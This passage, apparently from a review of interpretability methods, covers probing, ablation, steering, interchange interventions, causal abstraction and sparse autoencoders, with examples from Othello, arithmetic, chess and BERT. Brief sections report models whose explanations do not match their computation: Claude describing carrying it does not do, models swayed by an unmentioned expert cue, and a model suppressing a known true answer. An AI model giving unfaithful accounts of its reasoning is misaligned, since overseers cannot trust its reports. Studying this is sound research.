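Li and colleagues also altered the model's activations until their non-linear probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

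The first study therefore had good evidence that the model used its encoding of the board, but described the board in terms that did not fit that encoding. At any single move, turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so an edit at one move has the same effect under either description. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72. The simplicity of this edit supports their account, but the evidence that separates the two categories comes from comparing Black's turns with White's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that drew only on the current player's earlier moves or only on the opponent's.

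The model does have information about colour, since a non-linear probe can recover it almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues warn that even whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the observer. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. In Othello, the rules give an independent reason to prefer "mine" and "yours", because Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. Many other tasks have no such symmetry to help the researcher choose between categories.

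"Mine" and "yours" also don't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board, and the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the model may need only simpler clues, such as whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in these late positions, so it may use both the board and the simpler clues. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, a category that neither set of labels includes.

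People playing Othello also think in terms of their own discs and their opponent's, while "black" and "white" are more natural for a spectator. The mismatch was therefore between two human points of view. An evaluator whose first category fails should try other familiar ones before concluding that the model's concepts are alien.

### How models add

Researchers face a similar choice of categories when they study arithmetic. Children learn to add the units, carry a one if the total is ten or more, and then add the tens. A researcher could look for columns and carries in a model, but the model could get the right answer in other ways.

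The earliest clear example came from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed point, like hours on a clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces this work to a 2022 finding that such networks arrange numbers in a circle. In 2023, Nanda and other researchers described the "Clock" method, in which the network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. If only the last digit matters, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. The number at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

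A network can hold an angle $x$ as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combine two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

In 2023, another group found that a different method, which they named "Pizza", described some networks trained on modular addition better than this account did. Knowing the task and that the numbers lie on a circle was therefore not enough to identify the computation.

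Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar structure in three language models with six to eight billion parameters, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number $a$ by a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T$ equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair for $T = 10$ repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, and the pair for $T = 2$ distinguishes even from odd. Plotted together, a steadily growing quantity and a circle make a helix, the shape of a spring.

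The researchers compared the helix with rivals that used only the circles, powers of the number $a$, or a standard statistical compression that makes no assumptions about numbers. While the model processed a problem such as 62 + 15, they replaced its activation for 62 with each method's reconstruction of the activation for 37. They then measured how much the model's score for 52, the answer to 37 + 15, went up. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, substituting the real activation raised such scores by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix raised them by 7.21, the circles by 6.83, the statistical compression by 6.13 and the powers of $a$ by 3.09.

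This is good evidence that repeating quantities matter for addition, though the helix only narrowly beat the circles alone. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it scored 5.16 and the statistical compression scored 6.65, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may use additional structure there. Researchers also disagree about how the models combine the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a version of the Clock method, while an earlier study of the same three models concluded that individual neurons apply a collection of rules of thumb.

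Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 by following two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the first puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. This matched neither of the two obvious possibilities the researchers had considered beforehand, that the model had memorised the answer and that it used the school method.

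When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such guidance. An evaluator who accepted Claude's explanation would have concluded from that alone that the model uses the carry as a category.

A probe might not reveal the evaluator's mistake. The last digits of two numbers determine whether adding them involves a carry, so a probe for "carry" could score well on a model that never carries. An intervention could distinguish carrying from the two-route method. Suppose the model is adding 36 and 59, and she alters only the last-digit route so that it treats 59 as if it ended in 1. Under the school method, 6 + 1 gives 7 with nothing to carry, so the answer becomes 87. If the other route still puts the sum between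 88 and 97, the answer becomes 97.

Beckmann and Queloz take parallel mechanisms as a sign that models' understanding is radically different from ours. Addition supports this only in part, since people also estimate a sum to check an exact answer. Claude, however, uses its estimate in working out the answer.

### Do chess concepts fade in deeper layers?

In Othello and arithmetic, researchers had a rival category that explained the model better. Without one, a low score is hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied whether a chess model shares six strategic concepts with human players, including control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight deep in the opponent's position, protected by pawns). The model has 18 layers and 270 million parameters, and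 it plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

For ordinary chess, the researchers used positions from a published suite that experts had labelled by concept. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings don't help. Strong players labelled these positions. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Two were linear and read only the token for the model's chosen move. The third was a small network that read all 79 tokens.

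In the early layers, the better probes identified the concepts with up to about 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the deeper layers, which matter more for choosing the move, shift towards alien representations.

The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit several less dramatic ones. The deeper layers might encode the same concepts in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as with colour in Othello. The third probe does not rule this out. With suitable weights it could have reproduced one of the linear probes exactly, yet it usually scored about 10 to 15 points lower, even in early layers. Its low scores must be partly due to the difficulty of training it on so few positions, so they are weak evidence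 of what the activations contain.

The information might also have moved or already been used. A model that has used a knight outpost to evaluate a move need not keep a record of the outpost next to that move. Something similar may happen in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues' best probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the seventh layer and 4.6 percent at the eighth and last, and nobody has explained the higher error rate by suggesting that the last layer has an alien concept of the board.

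The high scores in early layers need as much caution as the low scores in later ones. The model receives the whole position as text, so a probe near the input may predict "pawn play in the centre" from where the pawns stand, even if the model hasn't grouped such positions together. Li and colleagues could measure this effect because they also probed an untrained network. Lomasov and colleagues report no such comparison.

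The Chess960 positions are a better test because they separate a strategic concept from the familiar arrangements that usually accompany it. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent with the best method. The paper describes the overall drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in its listed results range from 1 to 12 percentage points. The probes evidently relied partly on familiar arrangements, but they still did much better than chance without them, which suggests that they had also picked up something more general.

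To show that the deeper layers use alien concepts, a researcher would have to identify one that predicts the activations better than the human concept does. Researchers tried something closer to this when they extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Finding the cases where rivals disagree

The Othello studies suggest a general procedure. The evaluator lists the categories the model might be using, finds inputs on which they disagree, and checks which category the activations follow. For knight outposts, one rival might be "a knight that no enemy pawn can attack", and another "a knight on a square where strong players often put one". A pawn-protected knight on an unusual square would count as an outpost but not fit the second rival. An ordinary test set may contain too few such cases for her to notice the difference. If two categories agree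 on 95 percent of positions, a probe that follows the wrong one perfectly will still score 95 percent.

An evaluator can train a probe only on inputs where the two categories give the same labels, then test it where the labels differ, as Nanda did with Black's and White's turns. Alternatively, she can train a separate probe for each category on the same activations and compare their accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues did. These probes need to be equally simple, because a flexible probe may predict both categories well and hide the difference between them. Non-linear probes for "black" and "white" were nearly as accurate as linear probes for "mine" and "yours".

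Klein used cases of disagreement to choose a probe that was less sensitive to a nuisance factor. There, the researcher has already decided what to measure, but an evaluator comparing rival categories has to be willing to give up her own. She should also set aside some cases of disagreement until the end, because if she tries twenty rivals on the same few positions, one may fit by luck.

If the activations don't consistently follow any of the categories, the right one may be missing from the evaluator's list, which is Räz's "bad lot" problem. The errors may still suggest a new candidate. In Othello, a colour probe trained on Black's turns makes systematic errors on White's turns, which suggests that the category needs to include whose turn it is.

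A model may also encode two categories at once, along different directions in its activations. For example, it could encode both the harmfulness of a request and its own refusal, although the two usually occur together. Harmless requests that the model refuses would then show that the two are distinct, but finding out which one affects the answer would require intervening on each direction.

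## Testing whether the model computes with the concept

An evaluator can intervene in three main ways to test whether a model uses a distinction when it writes its answer. She can delete a direction from the activation, push the activation along that direction, or copy in part of the activation from a different input.

### Deleting a direction and pushing along it

Ablating a direction means removing an activation's component along it, so that every input scores zero on it. For an activation $h$ and a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the formula

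$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

A picture with activation (2, 1, 3) scores 2.0 along the stripe direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2.0 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which scores 0. If the network no longer recognises zebras, it was presumably relying on something along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so adding 3 times the stripe direction to the original activation gives (3.8, 3.4, 3), which scores 5.0. The evaluator then checks whether the network identifies zebras in pictures that have none.

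If an ablation has little effect, the model may still be using the concept, because it may encode the same information along other directions, as BERT does with gender. In *Refit the Probe*, removing the probe's direction did more damage than removing any of 200 control directions, but it did not erase the property. The remedy is to train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe can still read the label, later layers may be able to read it too.

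Steering can appear to work for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that almost never gave its answers to reasoning problems in the required format. After steering, it scored between 94 and 100 percent, because steering had made it print the required format with the target label in it, without repairing its reasoning. In another case, the score stayed the same even though the model went from getting every "entailment" item right and every "contradiction" item wrong to the reverse.

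### Transplanting a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. The evaluator runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source. She then runs the model on the base again, replaces one internal value with the value from the same place in the source run, and lets the run finish.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The base is (2 + 3) + 4 = 9 and the source is (6 + 1) + 5 = 12. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $a + b$ and stores the result. In that case the transplant replaces 5 with 7, the network adds the base's own 4, and the answer is 11. If the network stores $b + c$ instead, the transplant replaces 7 with 6, the network adds the base's own 2, and the answer is 8. Other answers would point to other possibilities:

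| What the transplanted value carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| nothing that later layers use | 9 |
| $a + b$ | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 8 |
| $a + c$ | 14 |
| $c$ alone | 10 |
| the whole sum | 12 |

The test works because these numbers give a different answer in each case. If the source were (1 + 4) + 5, $a + b$ would be 5 in both runs, and the answer would stay at 9 whether the network stored $a + b$ or the transplant had no effect.

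The model would also answer 11 if the transplanted value held $a$ and $b$ as separate numbers that a later layer adds, because replacing 2 and 3 with 6 and 1 gives 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. To check for this, the evaluator could look for a part of the value that carries $a$ alone. Transplanting only that part would give 6 + 3 + 4 = 13.

*CausalGym* (2024) applies the same method to grammar, using 29 tasks built from pairs of sentences that differ in one linguistic feature. It measures how far a transplant shifts the odds from the continuation that fits the base sentence to the one that fits the source sentence.

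### Causal abstraction and the search for an alignment

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. The evaluator writes a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "compute $a + b$, then add $c$", and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

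Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of base and source pairs on which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\,\right]$$

Here $N(b_i, s_i)$ is the network's answer to base $b_i$ after a transplant from source $s_i$, $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline because a transplant with no effect can still score well. For example, if the swap should leave the answer unchanged in 300 of 1,000 pairs, such a transplant scores 30 percent on a network that adds correctly, so it is better to report accuracy on only the pairs where the answer should change.

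The evaluator also has to decide which part of the network to transplant. In 2023, Geiger and others proposed distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to transplant instead of relying on single units. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the transplant changes only the component along $v$:

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (1, 3) and the source activation is (4, 2), their components along $v$ are 3.0 and 4.0. The transplant adds 1.0 times $v$ to the base, giving (1.6, 3.8), whose component is 4.0. The search tries this on many pairs and adjusts $v$, or a set of perpendicular directions, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, without changing the network itself. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a label, this search looks for the edit that produces the predicted change in the answer.

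### Removing a property cleanly

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to read it, deleted the probe's direction, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer read the property. Eftekharizadeh notes in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) that they also deleted an equal number of random directions and tested whether restoring the property undid the damage. Elazar's team found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it.

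*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) extended the method so that an edit could change a property's value. This is useful for properties like grammatical number. Nearly every English subject is singular or plural, so erasing number would leave an activation that the model would hardly ever produce.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how cleanly six methods edit BERT's activations. BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The edits were supposed to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", but not that of the nearer noun, "keys". The researchers checked this with separate validation probes, trained on other sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were unrelated.

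An edit is complete if the validation probe's output for "boy" then matches the intended value, and selective if its output for "keys" has not changed. (This selectivity is not the same as Hewitt and Liang's.) If an edit is meant to make "boy" plural and the probe's probability for "plural" is then 0.8, the completeness is 0.8. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which here is 0.73. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but far from complete, so its reliability is low.

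Every method traded one quality against the other, and none was reliable at all layers. At every layer, edits that replaced a value were more reliable than edits that deleted it. Non-linear edits worked better in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers. Canby and colleagues also found that the more reliable edits changed BERT's behaviour more. This supports the view that BERT uses the subject's number. If the effects had come mainly from accidental damage to other properties, the more reliable edits should have had less effect.

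### Comparing the effect with a control

Almost any large enough change to an activation will alter the output somehow. The evaluator therefore has to compare her edit with edits unrelated to the concept, and should do so on inputs she did not use to find the direction.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) follows this procedure with models that answer correctly until they receive an outdated document. The experimenters computed a direction from the difference between current and outdated statements, then steered along it to try to restore the correct answers. On questions they had set aside, this restored at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than 20 random directions of the same length. A positive control, an intervention meant to show that the set-up could alter the output, changed 11 of the medical answers and 12 of the legal ones. An older run on a different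 model restored up to 27 percent of answers, but its only comparison was a single random direction at a single strength, and the paper treats it as exploratory.

Random directions may still be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh prefaced multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though they seldom mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses the information about which answer the expert chose while it writes the explanation.

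In Llama-3.2-3B, a small set of directions almost perfectly recovered which answer the expert had named. Deleting the expert-answer information along these directions affected the explanation more than deleting directions that matched the general spread of the activations, which many researchers would have accepted as proof that the model uses the information. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted new directions by the same procedure, deleting those produced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect, so most of the effect evidently did not depend on which answer the expert had named. The scrambling also changed some other relations among the answers, so the test was severe but not perfectly clean.

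Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each edit changed the activations, because directions of equal length can produce edits of unequal size. For example, ablating (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation (2, 1, 3) moves it by 2.0, but ablating (0, 0, 1) moves it by 3.0. In a fourth model, an interchange along the expert-answer directions passed every test Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, but its edits were roughly three times as large as one control's and twelve times as large as the other's, so their size might explain the result. In the same model, deletion had an effect that looked reliable on the data used to choose the layer but disappeared on the final test data.

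When an edit fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use is "not established", since the model may use the information through another layer or direction. A negative result is more informative if the evaluator reports the smallest effect the test could have detected. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) does this for each of its null results. It follows models through training and reports that their representations become readable before edits along the same directions affect the answer.

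### Logical validity

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish can fly; Rex is a fish; so Rex can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) studied this concept in language models using probes, behaviour and interventions, and the three gave different results. According to Eftekharizadeh, probes could decode validity almost perfectly from the activations even where the models' own judgements were close to chance. Edits along the probe's direction had weak effects, which were not specific to that direction when compared with the effects of edits along random directions.

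The models may encode validity without using it when they answer. Or the probe may have learned some feature of how the arguments were built that correlates with validity in the test material. The edits might also have missed the place where the models use the information. Eftekharizadeh points out that the study's only controls were random directions, with no direction fitted to scrambled labels. The missing control matters less than it would for a positive result, since the edits did not clearly pass even the easier comparison with random directions.

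Experiments on other kinds of reasoning give similar results. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe read the correct answers to short problems about relations perfectly from a model that answered "yes" to nearly everything. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Deleting the direction that a probe had used to tell true from false did not restore the true answer on any of them. Deleting the direction for the false answer restored it on 11, which shows that this kind of edit can work.

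A low probe score also does not show that the model makes no use of an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares probes and transplants in image models that count objects, and finds that the models use some activations with low probe scores and make little use of some with high scores.

The evaluator also has to choose an output that should depend on the concept. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which small components of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a probe's toxicity score and which contribute to the model's next word. Removing the components that contribute only to the toxicity score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. Removing those that contribute only to the next word changed the word every time and barely moved the score. They conclude that encoding a concept and producing the output rely on separable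 mechanisms. But toxicity often has no bearing on the next word. If they had asked the model whether the text was toxic, removing the components that contribute only to the toxicity score might have changed its answer.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A transplant can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A network with three units is enough to show how it happens.

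The network receives a number $x$ and should return it. The first unit copies $x$, but nothing reads that unit. The second is always 0, although the output would count it double. The third also copies $x$, and the output counts it once. The output is therefore

$$2u_2 + u_3 = 2 \times 0 + x = x$$

For a base of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and for a source of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Transplanting the source's component along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction stored $x$. Ablation is just as misleading, since deleting the direction from the base changes the output from 1 to 0 even though the network computes its answer from the third unit, which neither edit touched.

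The first unit carries information about $x$ and the second influences the output, but in normal operation they are not connected. Transplanting either unit alone changes nothing. Makelov and his co-authors found similar cases in language models, in tasks where the model had to complete a sentence with the right name or recall a fact. They also described a successful transplant in a case where earlier work had already shown where the model kept the information.

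Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and his co-authors had trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network is still proof that an evaluator can get a perfect interchange score while looking in the wrong place, though it does not establish how often this happens. To check for the problem, she can remove the part of her direction that does not affect later layers and repeat the transplant. In the example, this would leave only the second unit, and the effect would disappear. She can also check whether the edited activation resembles any that the network produces by itself. In the example it does not, because the second unit is never 2 on a real input.

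### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Distributed alignment search looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Denis Sutter and colleagues dropped this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be aligned with any neural network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

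A network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows roughly why. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can work out from the activations that the base was (2, 3, 4) and the source was (6, 1, 5). It can then compute that the answer should be 11 and put in an activation that makes the network output 11, such as the one for (5, 5, 1). The network passes the test for storing $a + b$. With a different mapping that puts in an activation for 8, it also passes the test for storing $b + c$. In both cases, the mapping has done the arithmetic that the evaluator attributes to the network.

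Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in language models with random, untrained weights. These models could not complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, but the mappings still reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent.

The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as the straight directions of distributed alignment search. A simple mapping can compute little itself, so its success is better evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues answer that this depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, and that without one there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In Othello-GPT, for example, "black" and "white" needed a non-linear mapping, while a linear one was enough for "mine" and "yours". This is a reason to prefer the second pair only if one already expects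 networks to encode what they use in a simple form.

A second reply is to require that the alignment generalise. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard connect causal abstraction with generalisation and prediction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). An evaluator could fit her mapping on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. This would catch a mapping that had merely memorised suitable replacements, but one that had itself learned to add might still pass. She should therefore also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If that reaches a similar accuracy, the result reflects the mapping's own capacity rather than anything the network learned in training.

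*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that an edit to a list of numbers counts as "changing $a + b$" only under an interpretation that links the edit to that variable. It argues that causal abstraction leads to an infinite regress unless researchers state this interpretation. Evaluators should therefore specify before the test which properties the edit should change and which it should leave alone.

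### What a successful intervention shows about boundaries

Suppose a transplant between sentences about "the man" and "the men" switches the verb between "waves" and "wave" almost every time, and the effect passes all these controls. Then the model uses a distinction that matches grammatical number for nouns like these. The result doesn't show which side of that distinction "scissors" or "each of the boys" would fall on, because neither was tested.

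Interchange can also help with these cases. The evaluator takes the number component of the activation for "each of the boys" and transplants it into a sentence about "the men". If the verb changes from "wave" to "waves", the model has encoded the phrase as singular, as grammar books do. If the verb stays the same, the model may have taken the number from "boys" instead. A set of such transplants would show where the model divides singular from plural, and the evaluator could compare that with English speakers' judgements.

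There is evidence that models' concept of logical validity has a different boundary from the logician's. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026) found that the directions for "valid" and "plausible" are closely aligned, so that steering along either one biases judgements of the other. An evaluator who steered only along the validity direction would see the models' verdicts change and might conclude that the models compute with the logician's concept.

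Their positive result does not necessarily contradict the weak effects that Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava found, because the two studies may have used different models, problems and ways of finding directions. The Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* judged between 81 and 91 percent of arguments correctly when they answered directly, far above chance. But an argument's plausibility affected the verdicts of all ten models in the study to some degree, though generally less when they reasoned step by step. People also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so the models' category of valid arguments may be closer to the way people judge arguments than to the textbook definition.

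## Extracting features without labels and counting what the labels miss

Every check so far starts with a category somebody thought of. Bertolazzi and colleagues decided to measure plausibility, which is how they found that language models blur it with validity. If the models also blur validity with a property nobody has named, that study could not have found it. Sparse autoencoders seem to remove this limit, because they break activations into features without labels.

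### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, that each feature has a direction, and that only a few features are active at a time. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $z$, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss:

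$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, a constant the researcher chooses. Training lowers the average loss over many activations. A larger $\lambda$ makes fewer features active but the reconstruction less accurate. Some newer designs replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the largest strengths.

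Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

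Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. Between 80 and 320 of the features are active at a time.

The loss uses no human labels, such as sentiment or horses, but it builds in the assumptions that the model's categories are directions, that they add together, and that few of them apply at once. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary and the text used to train it. Early results encouraged the view that the categories come from the model, since dictionaries for small language models turned out to contain features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, but those categories may also depend on the assumptions and the researcher's choices.

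### Naming the features

Training produces features as directions without names. There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a short description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace this practice to work by Steven Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL.

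Bills and his co-authors scored each description by having a second language model use it to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so this figure is weak evidence of how well a sparse autoencoder's features would score.

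Later tests are easier. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. They then gave the description to a second copy, along with 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, and asked it to sort them. Across 200 features from one type of autoencoder, it sorted 90 percent of the passages correctly.

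As in Network Dissection, a feature that responds only to left legs could be mistaken for a feature for legs in general, because few of the random passages would mention right legs. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models often describe features too broadly, and that the description can change with the prompt and the model that writes it.

### Ranking dictionaries by human labels

Researchers still use human categories when they compare dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025) is a collection of tests for making these comparisons. In its sparse probing test, researchers take labelled examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and find the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups. They then measure how well a probe can predict the label from only those features, or from the best one alone. The labels include professions, product types, sentiment, natural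 and programming languages, and news topics. Another test measures whether an edit can change one fact without changing related facts. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

These tests are reasonable for someone who wants to find or edit those particular concepts, but they are a poor guide to whether a dictionary contains the model's own categories. If a model sorted news by a distinction that cuts across "sport" and "business", a dictionary that captured that distinction perfectly could score lower than one that happened to match the editors' headings.

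*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering a model to bring a given concept into its answers to instructions. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, dampening much of the early enthusiasm for the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They find that sparse autoencoders can come close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports better steering in three models after choosing features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token.

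The features were therefore more useful than the first results suggested, but researchers needed a good way to find them, which often means using labels. *MAxBench* (2026), for example, scores every feature by how well its activity separates labelled examples of a concept from examples without it, and tries nine thresholds for each feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any label by chance. So the chosen feature also needs to be tested on new examples.

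### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the features were the model's own units, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same ones, except that larger dictionaries would be more complete. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

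Earlier researchers had seen features split in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had separate features for its letters, digits and encoded text. To test whether larger dictionaries only split features, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now included twice.

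They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the small dictionaries were incomplete. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that training had combined them. In the example above, if (1, 0) stands for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", then (0.6, 0.8) is a feature for "blue square", and using it lowers the penalty even though it adds no information.

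Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This shows that many features can be divided, but not that the parts are the real units. The second autoencoder left nearly half of the variance in the directions unexplained, and it used the same kind of method as the first. GPT-2 may represent Einstein both as a single unit and as a combination of parts such as "famous", "German" and "scientist".

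Absorption is a subtler fault. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for words that begin with S, and a larger one adds a feature for "snake". The snake feature's direction can include the part that represents the initial S, so leaving the S feature off for "snake" lowers the penalty, even though the S feature's label still covers that word. An evaluator who used the S feature to test whether the model knows that "snake" begins with S would wrongly conclude that the model does not.

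### Dictionaries that learned very little

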